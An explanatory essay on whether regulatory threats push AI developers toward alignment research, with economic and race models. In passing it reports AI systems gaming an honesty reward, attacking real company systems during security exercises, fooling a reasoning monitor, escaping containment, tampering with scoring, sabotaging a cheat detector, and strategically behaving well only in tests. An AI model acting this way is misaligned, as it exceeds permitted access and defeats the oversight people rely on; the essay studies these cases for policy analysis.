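# Do government demands make AI developers work on alignment? How national policy shapes safety research

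## What does it mean for a government to demand that AI developers solve alignment?

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Much of this work takes place inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments have begun to regulate these companies, and some people argue that a regulatory threat can lead to safety research. A regulatory threat is a credible prospect that the state will block, restrict or penalise a system unless its developer meets some condition. On this view, if the state can keep a system off the market until its developer shows that it is safe, the developer gains a commercial reason to find out how to make it safe.

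A legislature can make something a company wants, such as permission to sell, depend on solving alignment, but it cannot order the discovery itself. So in practice, governments usually demand something related, such as passing a test or publishing a safety plan, and the company may or may not respond by studying alignment.

### The weak and the strong form of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that state pressure increases safety research of some kind. Safety research covers all technical work to reduce harm from AI, from studying how a model forms its goals to securing a data centre with locks. Evidence for the weak form would include records of the staff, money or computing power that developers devote to safety before and after a measure, and some reason to think the increase would not have happened anyway. The second is harder to provide, because a company that has just had a public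 accident, or whose customers want assurances, may expand its safety teams even when no law is planned. A comparison with developers the law does not cover would help, but there are few frontier developers and the same rules tend to cover most of them.

The strong form of the claim is that government pressure increases alignment research by enough to matter. Supporting it requires separating alignment research from other safety spending and showing that the added research changed how AI systems behave.

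There is no agreed measure of "enough". *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the quantities with an economic model of a developer during a period of rapid AI progress. The developer divides its computing power between capabilities research (work that makes AI systems able to do more), safety research and paying customers, so the safety share can grow only if another shrinks. In Gan's baseline, safety research gets 5 percent of the computing power, and the chance that people permanently lose control of AI is 75 percent. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period, and the developer puts the freed computing power into safety research early, the chance falls to 51 percent. From a starting risk of 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

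Gan based these figures on judgments about risk and does not offer them as estimates. But they illustrate how much the two claims can differ, because in the scenario a large, well-timed increase in safety research still leaves roughly even odds of disaster. Gan also assumes that all the safety research addresses misalignment, which may not be true of a real company's safety budget.

### Why alignment remains unsolved

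Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to work on a spreadsheet until the error warnings disappear, and the assistant deletes the warnings without fixing the errors. Similar shortcuts turn up when developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a scorer rates the model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training on one model that February. Among other faults, the model kept gaming a reward meant to measure honesty, piling on disclaimers and caveats to raise its score.

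A more serious case came to light in the summer of 2026. Anthropic later published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it. Another, Claude Mythos 5, kept calling its surroundings a simulation despite strong evidence against this. When researchers re-ran that episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributed the failures to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing the assigned task. It found no other goals and no attempt to evade oversight.

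Alignment is difficult partly because developers train a model on a finite set of situations and need it to behave well in all the others. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it produces its answers), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Earlier that year, researchers at Anthropic had found that showing a model examples of good conduct is often insufficient. Teaching it to explain why some actions are better than others worked better, as did training it on richer descriptions of its intended character. Some of this training improved behaviour even in tests that were very different from the training material.

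Training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI traced the effect to a pattern of internal activity and could make a model more or less aligned by turning that pattern up or down. This is real progress in understanding the mechanism, but Qureshi (2026), summarising an interview with Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, reports that stronger models are more vulnerable to the effect than weaker ones.

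The other difficulty is checking whether a model is aligned, which matters more to a regulator. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in the summer's incidents, and the company says that building tests that predict behaviour in real use is an open research problem. In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far simulation results carry over to real use. It also tested an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing real was at stake. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves such monitors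 less to read.

Researchers disagree about how bad the current state of alignment is. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). The essay *Returning to ARC* is more pessimistic, arguing that developers have only crude tools for controlling how models generalise and that there is a significant risk that today's alignment research will not carry over to AI more capable than people. If that is right, a government that demands alignment is demanding two things, of which inspectors can examine only the first: better behaviour from systems now on sale, and a method that will work for systems that do not yet exist.

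### Four kinds of safety research

Alignment research is work on how to produce or verify alignment. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could cheat at, to see how cheating would affect its character. In simulations, the trained model tended to escape its containment and attack outside systems, and it would also tamper with its own scoring. The model did not misbehave as much before this training.

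Misuse safeguards stop people from using a model to do harm. The standard example is a classifier, a program that checks requests and replies and blocks prohibited ones, such as requests for help writing malware.

Security work protects models, data and computers from theft and intrusion, and increasingly from the models themselves. For example, in 2026 Anthropic set a computing cluster to block all outgoing traffic by default.

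Testing measures what a model can do and how it behaves. The US government does some of this testing through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

The lines between these categories are not perfectly clear. Inventing a way to detect hidden misbehaviour counts as alignment research, for instance, while running an established test on the next model counts as testing. The line between safety research and capabilities research is also unclear. Gan notes that outsiders find it hard to tell the two apart, and that legitimate safety work can also make models more capable.

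A single accident can involve all four kinds. In the security exercises of 2026, the enclosures leaked, the misuse safeguards were deliberately off so that evaluators could measure the models' full abilities, and no earlier test had combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no solution within bounds. The alignment failure was the models' own conduct. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the enclosures had been sealed. Better security alone could therefore satisfy a government that demanded only that no such incident happen again, even if the models remained as reckless as before.

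### The levers a state has

States can reach a company's research budget by several routes, and most of them run through its revenue.

| Lever | How it could reach the research budget |
|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Publishing test results and safety plans exposes thin work to customers, investors and courts, so a company may pay for research it would be embarrassed to lack. |
| Pre-release testing | A model that does badly in an official test may reach the market late, which makes it worth spending money beforehand on doing well. |
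| Licensing | A company without a licence cannot sell, so any research that the licence conditions require becomes a cost of doing business. |
| Liability | A company that must pay for the harm its systems cause saves money through research that makes harm less likely. |
| Withdrawal orders | An order that takes a deployed system out of use cuts off its income, so a company may fund research that makes such an order less likely or shorter. |
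| Purchasing | Government agencies can refuse to buy systems that lack certain safety properties, which turns research on those properties into a sales expense. |
| Research funding | Grants pay for research directly, inside companies or outside them, and produce methods and trained people that companies can take on. |

Governments already use some of these levers. California and New York have disclosure laws for frontier developers, the European Union has the AI Act, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

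Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules that would bind Anthropic and its main rivals. Developers would have to test their models, publish the results, engage independent evaluators and maintain a strong security programme. The government could block dangerous releases and impose penalties that are tied to global revenue and rise with repeated violations. The proposal names four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could amplify the other three. Of these, alignment research most directly addresses loss of control. A company could do a good deal to satisfy a regulator about biological weapons and cyberattacks with misuse safeguards.

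Official testing also focuses on security. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said in May 2026 that AI models should be released once "proven safe — just like an FDA drug", a standard that sounds as if it would include alignment. But Goldman found that the administration framed its new interest in evaluations around immediate national security risks, above all cyberattacks. Rob van der Veer, a software security specialist quoted by Goldman, thought vetting can motivate developers to invest more in resilience, though he expects models to remain fragile however much anyone tests them. This is an informed opinion about incentives, and it concerns resilience in general rather than alignment.

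Timing also limits several of the levers, because a licence to sell or a test before release takes effect late in a model's development. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out that the incidents of that summer occurred during research, development and testing, before the models involved were released to the public. They attribute the danger to alignment being unsolved and want legal rules for the development process itself.

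Research funding is the policy tool that can target alignment explicitly. The Alignment Project, an international fund backed by governments, companies and philanthropists, offers more than £15 million for research on alignment and on keeping AI systems under control, including economic theory on the incentives of AI agents. This is small compared with corporate budgets. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover companies that spend over $1 billion on AI research and development, and the fund is about 2 percent of that threshold.

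### Volume and direction

The volume of safety research is how much a developer does, and its direction is which problems it addresses. Policy can change either without the other. Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers, 40 of them on alignment. A new law requires detailed tests of whether AI models help with weapons, with a close deadline. The company hires 20 people to do the testing and, to meet the deadline, moves 10 more over from alignment. Its safety staff has grown by a fifth, but its alignment staff has shrunk by a quarter. Some of the new effort may also be compliance work, which aims to satisfy a rule or its tests, whether or not it reduces the underlying risk.

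Something similar can happen without a law. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Where necessary, the company prioritized this effort over other work, including research. Safety work in the broad sense clearly grew, and most of the growth Anthropic describes was in security. The company gave no figure for how much alignment research gained or lost.

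Public commitments also blur the distinction between the volume of research and its direction. Gan writes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI, which specified both. A 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use specified mainly a volume. Outsiders would struggle to check either, and published output is a poor substitute. Anthropic's research pages list 38 posts from the team that stress-tests its models and 35 from the interpretability team, but a post may represent a week's work or a year's.

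The direction of safety research can also change while the amount stays the same. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from a long-term attempt to understand neural networks completely to work that should help within about 18 months, largely because the company needs to investigate and catch misbehaviour now. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) described a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Someone who noticed only the change of subject and a new law in the same year might easily conclude that the law caused the change.

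Alignment problems differ in how easily progress on them can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy, that have public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the agents had not trained against. The paper contrasts these faults with problems that have no such benchmark, like scalable oversight, the question of how people can supervise AI work they cannot check themselves.

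A legal standard based on a benchmark score would target measurable problems, where progress is becoming easier. Developers could then report a lot of genuine new alignment research without working on scalable oversight. But if automated researchers took over the measurable problems, people might have more time for the others.

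## Why might a regulatory threat lead a company to invest in alignment research?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote the AI forecast *Situational Awareness*, made a commercial case for alignment research in *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023). He argued that people who want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), whether to beat China or to make useful products, should pay for alignment research even if safety does not interest them.

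Aschenbrenner expected the public to react to AI much as it had to covid. In February 2020 most Americans were paying little attention to covid, and a few weeks later the country was in lockdown. He thought concern about AI would rise in a similar way as models became more capable and their failures more frightening, and that journalists, employees, company boards and national security officials would all put pressure on developers. He predicted a clumsy response, but one strong enough to obstruct the release of any system that many experts thought might be catastrophic.

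A company might have the computing power, money and customers to deploy a system and still be unable to, because it could not show that the system was aligned. Developers aligned their models mainly by having people rate the answers and training the model on the ratings. But people cannot reliably rate work they cannot follow, such as 100,000 lines of code from a model more capable than they are. In a companion essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner estimated that about 300 people were working on the problem, against perhaps 100,000 in machine learning overall. He therefore expected that developers would have a system that was only probably safe when it was time to release it, and he doubted that the public would accept that level of assurance.

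Aschenbrenner notes that a regulatory barrier in only half of all possible futures is enough to make alignment very valuable to a company. Suppose the right to deploy is worth $10 billion, and there is a 50 percent chance that only developers with a convincing alignment method will get it. A method that secures permission is then worth up to $5 billion to the company.

### How the argument has held up

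The public reaction has largely come, though it took about three years. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett made an FDA comparison that echoed Aschenbrenner's, and the order against Anthropic followed in June. In July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), it would make the largest developers hire licensed outside auditors.

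Less evidence supports the idea that alignment would decide who may deploy. The US administration is focused on national security, so misuse safeguards may do more than alignment to win its approval. Uncertainty about alignment has also not kept models off the market, since Anthropic sells its models despite the known gaps in its audits. However, Aschenbrenner was writing about systems well beyond human ability, so this part of his prediction has not yet been fully tested.

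Companies' behaviour is also mixed evidence. In 2023, a few months after the essay, OpenAI pledged computing power for alignment, although no law required it to. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that OpenAI later disbanded its superalignment team, its only team for controlling future superhuman systems. A company that expected to lose its market without an alignment solution would have had a strong reason to keep that team.

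One reader who replied to *Want to win the AGI race?* put the chance that alignment would be the binding constraint at about 50%. The reader drew the opposite lesson from covid, because scientists continued to do a lot of dangerous research on viruses even though the pandemic had made people more worried about laboratory leaks.

### A simple model of permission

Suppose a company gains *V* if the government allows it to deploy a model, and nothing otherwise. The chance of permission, *q*, depends on how much the company spends on alignment research, *a*, and on lobbying, *l*. The company chooses *a* and *l* to maximise

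*q*(*a*, *l*) × *V* − *a* − *l*

The company will keep adding to its alignment budget as long as each extra dollar brings in more than a dollar of expected gain. If regulatory permission is worth $2 billion to the company, an extra $1 million of research has to raise the chance of getting it by more than 0.05 percentage points to be worth funding.

A threat therefore increases alignment spending only if that spending improves the company's chances. If the government bans a type of model no matter what its developer does, *q* is zero at every level of spending, and research earns the company nothing. An official who approved models by tossing a coin would also give no incentive, even though half of all applications would fail. A ban that ends when developers meet a stated condition can give an incentive, because research can help them meet it. Proposals to slow AI development by law raise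 the same question.

Even when alignment research would help, the company may prefer another option, such as lobbying. In a hypothetical case, alignment work costs $200 million and adds 30 percentage points to the chance of permission, while lobbying costs $50 million and adds 25 points. Doing both adds only 32 points, because each matters less once the company has done the other.

| Choice | Cost | Added chance of permission | Net gain if *V* is $2 billion | Net gain if *V* is $4 billion |
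|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment work only | $200 million | 30 points | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Lobbying only | $50 million | 25 points | $450 million | $950 million |
| Both | $250 million | 32 points | $390 million | $1,030 million |

When permission is worth $2 billion, the company lobbies but does no alignment research, even though the regulatory threat is real and the research would help. Once the company has lobbied, the research would raise its chance of getting permission by 7 percentage points. That increase is worth $140 million, less than the $200 million the research would cost.

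When permission is worth $4 billion, the company does both. This is somewhat encouraging because the largest developers have a lot at stake. Trout reports that OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025. For a company of that size, the cost of alignment research may matter less than whether the research affects the government's decision. The model also includes only one company, and rivals can change what permission is worth.

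### When a threat would work

A regulatory threat will lead a company to do alignment research only if the company believes the threat, the government's test measures alignment, there is no easier way to get permission, and there is enough time to do the research.

Whether a company believes a regulatory threat depends partly on the size of the penalty. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that California's disclosure law for frontier developers limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For a company with a $2 billion product, that is 0.05 percent of the product's value. The threat is also weaker if the government needs the company. Trout argues that US administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as vital to the economy and national security,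 so developers may expect help after a disaster. Officials also leave office, and a company that looks further ahead than they do may wait for the next administration. In the discussion under his *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Maxwell Tabarrok argued that companies have more reason than politicians to think about the long term, because a company's value today reflects its future income.

A company can cheaply avoid pressure to invest in alignment research by lobbying or by choosing a lenient auditor. Under most current proposals for private auditing, developers would select and pay their own auditors. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the firms whose securities they rated. He also criticises SB 813, a failed California bill that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits. In his view, such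 protection replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow one to do whatever certification requires.

Large companies may also shape the rules themselves, which is known as regulatory capture. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the discussion of Tabarrok's essay that rules based on testing and fixing models were at high risk of capture. He feared a pause that would spare the big companies that most needed to stop. In the same discussion, Richard Ngo said he thought supporters of regulation had written very little about how capture could increase the danger from AI. Another participant said that nearly all the policy specialists they knew had considered it.

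A company needs time to respond to a regulatory threat with research, which takes longer than lobbying or extra training before a test. If a company has a month to satisfy the government, it can apply methods it already has, but it probably cannot invent a new one. Start-ups can spare even less time for research. Trout notes that many are losing money quickly and could fail if growth stalls, so falling behind a competitor may worry their managers more than a rare catastrophe.

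### Why a good test is the hardest condition to meet

A government can increase a penalty or extend a deadline by changing the law, but it can't legislate a reliable measure of alignment. If it uses an unreliable one, companies will spend money on improving their scores. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines for regulation as companies optimising for a metric once it becomes a compliance target, instead of for the outcome it was meant to capture. Scores can also mislead for more mundane reasons. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several, including test questions that leak into the training data and results that change with the wording of a prompt.

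*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers told models how to cheat at coding tasks, and the models then learned to cheat in real training environments. They went on to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked the model in the main experiment to write a program to detect this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the program in 12 percent of trials. Standard safety training made the models behave well in tests that resembled ordinary chats, but they remained misaligned when working as agents. A regulator who relied on chat tests would have approved the models, and the developer would have had no regulatory reason to look further.

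A sufficiently capable model might also behave well in a test so that it gets deployed. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI and, if satisfied with the result, deploys a second copy. With the paper's example payoffs, a misaligned AI gains 1 if it takes its preferred harmful action after deployment and nothing if it isn't deployed. If the AI can tell a test from real use, its best plan is to behave well in the test and badly afterwards. If it can't, it has to follow the same policy in both. It would fail the test if it always behaved badly, and would never take the harmful action if it always behaved well, so its best policy is to choose at random. It then passes the test and goes on to misbehave at most a quarter of the time.

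Research that made tests harder for models to recognise would make a regulatory threat more effective. But a developer whose model already passes the test has little commercial reason to pay for that research.

In 2023, a commenter called Akash raised a version of this objection in reply to Aschenbrenner's essay *Want to win the AGI race?*. Akash argued that commercial pressure rewards systems that appear to do what users want, so companies would fix embarrassing failures, such as the bizarre behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that year, and neglect harder problems such as deception. Another commenter replied that Aschenbrenner was relying on governments as well as customers, and that governments might use tests that are harder to fool. Their disagreement therefore depends on how much better official tests can become.

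One partial solution is to require an argument as well as a score. Kokotajlo has suggested that developers publish what goals and limits their AI systems are supposed to have, and their reasons for believing that the systems have them. Outside researchers could then at least see when an argument is weak. This would help most if a company could lose its permission because of a weak argument.

### Liability

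A government can also raise the expected cost of an unsafe system by making its developer pay for any harm. A company with a 1 percent chance of having to pay $1 billion has a reason to spend up to $10 million to remove that risk. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said the main advantage of liability is that the government does not need to know how to make AI safe. Companies have most of the expertise, so liability leaves them to work out how.

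The threat of liability works less well for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it has, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company expects to pay only $20 million. It would therefore reject a $50 million research programme that eliminated the risk. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

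In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts would apply strict liability, so victims would not have to prove negligence. When an AI system caused a smaller harm that showed a risk of a larger one, the court would add punitive damages on top of compensation to reflect the larger harm that could have happened.

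*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part, and several become ill and sue. If deploying the system had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the company would owe a millionth of the value of everything that extinction would destroy. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, at the roughly $10 million per life that US agencies use, that comes to $80 billion.

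A formula divides the punitive damages between the victims:

*S* = *N* × (*C*P / *C*T) × (*E*P / *E*A)

*S* is the punitive award to one victim, and *N* is the total expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation. *C*P is this victim's compensation, and *C*T is the total compensable harm that the company could have expected to cause. *E*P measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would reduce the catastrophic risk, and *E*A is the average of that figure across all compensable injuries. Suppose *N* is $1 billion, the victim suffered a tenth of the compensable harm, and precautions against this injury would reduce the catastrophic risk 1.5 times as much as the average. The victim would then receive $150 million in punitive damages.

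The formula is meant to reward research on the underlying danger. A company that prevented some of the small accidents but left *N* unchanged would owe the same total in punitive damages. But a company that prevented all of them would owe nothing, however dangerous its systems remained. Replying to readers of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledged that companies might concentrate on eliminating these warning signs, and that the proposal would be a weak deterrent if executives expected few small accidents before a large one.

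The proposal also needs an estimate of how likely a model was to cause a catastrophe, which requires much of the knowledge that regulators lack. In a 2024 commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil called this a "formidable epistemic challenge", but argued that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly. He thinks juries can be imprecise as long as they do not consistently guess too high or too low. This is a lower standard than a licensing test would need, because a company would respond to the average award it expected, not to a single verdict.

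Current US law does not allow most of this. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on harm that did not occur. Weil expects that legislatures would have to change the law. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability itself could leave potential victims worse off if their insurance costs rose by more than the added safety was worth.

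In November 2025, seven families sued frontier developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, according to *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026). These cases give companies a reason to study how models treat vulnerable users, which is part of alignment, but less reason to study loss of control.

### Insurance and research that helps rivals

If the law required developers to carry liability insurance, insurers would have a reason to check how safe the developers' systems are. Weil argues that insurers would judge risk more honestly than auditors paid by developers, because an insurer loses money when it underestimates the risk. Insurers could charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, which would give developers a reason to make their models easier to understand. These incentives depend on developers being legally liable, as Weil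 and Arnold (2025) stress in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, because a company that nobody can sue has little to insure against.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, at first thought the main problem was that developers could not pay for the harm they caused. He changed his mind after comparing their finances with the insurance available. Insurers cover at most about $20 billion for one company, while Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have hundreds of billions in assets. He now thinks competition and the economics of research matter more.

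Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a company that fixes this can sell more. Reducing the risk of a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage. The research is also expensive upfront, and competitors can often use the results without paying for them. Suppose a company could spend $200 million on an alignment method worth $100 million to each of five developers, including itself. The industry would gain $500 million, but the company would recover only half its costs, so it would not do the research.

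A similar problem can arise between a developer and its customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The supplier may invest too little in safety because its negotiated fees capture only part of the benefit to the firms. A legal minimum standard raises investment, but a strict one lowers profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. The model covers relatively minor errors, such as bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophes.

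A permission rule could partly solve the problem of research benefiting rivals, since a company that can prove its system is aligned gains a market that others cannot enter. But Aschenbrenner noted that companies may keep alignment methods secret if those methods become a competitive advantage. Each company would then do more research internally, while the others repeated it or went without.

Trout would instead require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The mutual could fund safety research, and its members would share the cost and the results. His model is the US nuclear industry, where a mutual insurer requires power plant owners to join a body that inspects plants and conducts research. The industry set up both organisations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although its plants already had liability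 insurance. Trout cites research that attributes part of the organisations' success to the continuing threat of stricter government regulation.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could do this for AI, because they have largely failed to do it for cybersecurity. Insurers lacked good data on attacks, assessed companies through questionnaires, and mostly set premiums by revenue or industry, so better security did little to reduce a company's premium. Insurers also brought in lawyers who helped keep details of incidents out of court, which reduced clients' liability without making them more secure. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a similar problem in AI today, where insurers often cannot tell which models a client uses or whether its claimed safeguards exist.

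Weil replies that insurers have covered new risks before, including satellite launches and nuclear reactors, by charging more where they had little evidence. But he concedes that the most extreme risks would hardly affect premiums, since no insurer could pay for them. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost more. He expects the precautions that prevent smaller losses to reduce the extreme risks too, such as better protection against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring. These are mainly security measures, and a developer could adopt all of them without learning how to give a model the right goals. Trout expects insurers to support work on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, testing for dangerous capabilities and perhaps interpretability. He does not expect them to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated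 to the products they insure.

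## How does competition between developers change what regulation achieves?

A regulatory threat encourages less alignment research if a company can lose its market to rivals while it does the research. Suppose a company needs six months to satisfy a regulator, and permission is worth $2 billion if its rivals have to wait as well. If a rival can launch immediately and take half the market, permission is worth only $1 billion. The company then has more reason to lobby against the rule, or to do the least that will pass, than it would if the rule delayed everyone equally.

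Researchers have studied competition between developers with formal models in which each company chooses between speed and safety and responds to what the others do. Researchers can use these models to work out which assumptions lead to a dangerous race and which kinds of rules would change it, but not to predict what OpenAI or Google will do next year.

### A race to build AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

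A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But its AI also becomes riskier in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

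*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take risks, since it can hardly win otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. At maximum enmity, the leader cuts precautions until the runner-up could overtake it only by taking none. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

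The formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Adding teams can reduce the danger in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and capability affects who wins much more than corner-cutting does. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

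In all three cases the most capable team wins, just as it would if nobody cut precautions. The model has no regulator, but it suggests that a rule binding every team could remove the danger without changing the winner. A rule that bound only the leader might let a less careful rival win.

### Why companies race even when they fear the result

Making AI safer takes staff and computing power as well as time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, more of the industry's resources go to speed as the number of firms grows. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching artificial general intelligence is negative. Dziuda explained in an account published by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that drops out would still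 suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well try to win.

In this model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too. A common rule can benefit all the firms for the same reason, so a company that asks for regulation may simply want relief from the pressure to keep up. The model also complicates the case for limiting computing power. Giving each firm more resources reduces the risk of catastrophe when there are few competitors, because firms put some of the extra into safety, but increases the risk when there are many.

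In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the motives for racing. The model covers a period in which AI speeds up AI research, and a catastrophe at any company would destroy the value of all of them. Each company therefore has some reason to slow down. It still goes faster than is best for the industry as a whole, because it counts only the damage to itself (which Gan calls the hazard externality) and because arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize (the contest).

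Slowing down gives safety research more time. Gan measures the benefit as *V*, the amount by which one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up over the whole period). With *N* companies, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if

*V* ≥ *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan's main example has three companies, with *r* at 0.25 percent, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half. The right-hand side is then about 8.3 percent a month, and the contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that. If a common rule set one pace to maximise the companies' joint payoff, any delay worth at least 0.25 percent a month would be justified.

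Gan then removes the two motives separately and together:

| Motives present | Computing power for capabilities research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 75% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The period lasts 18 months when companies race and 69 months under the common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates 91 percent of the difference in risk between the two cases, but removing it after the hazard externality eliminates only 39 percent. The two motives strengthen each other, because a company that ignores two thirds of the damage responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the difference, but this falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead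 of 75.

These shares depend heavily on Gan's assumption that racing companies put half their computing power into capabilities research. Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce that result, but no strength produces it if the period lasts less than about 13 months.

The model is more informative about which policies would work. If one of the three companies adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, but a rule binding all three companies would reduce it by about four times as much.

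A rule that required more safety research would also lose some of its effect, because companies would speed up in response. If every company had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the companies would increase capabilities research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common pace, it would fall to 4.1 percent. Speeding up would also offset some of the benefit of better research. If each month of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent, but companies would speed up and bring it back to 66. Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety without limiting speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

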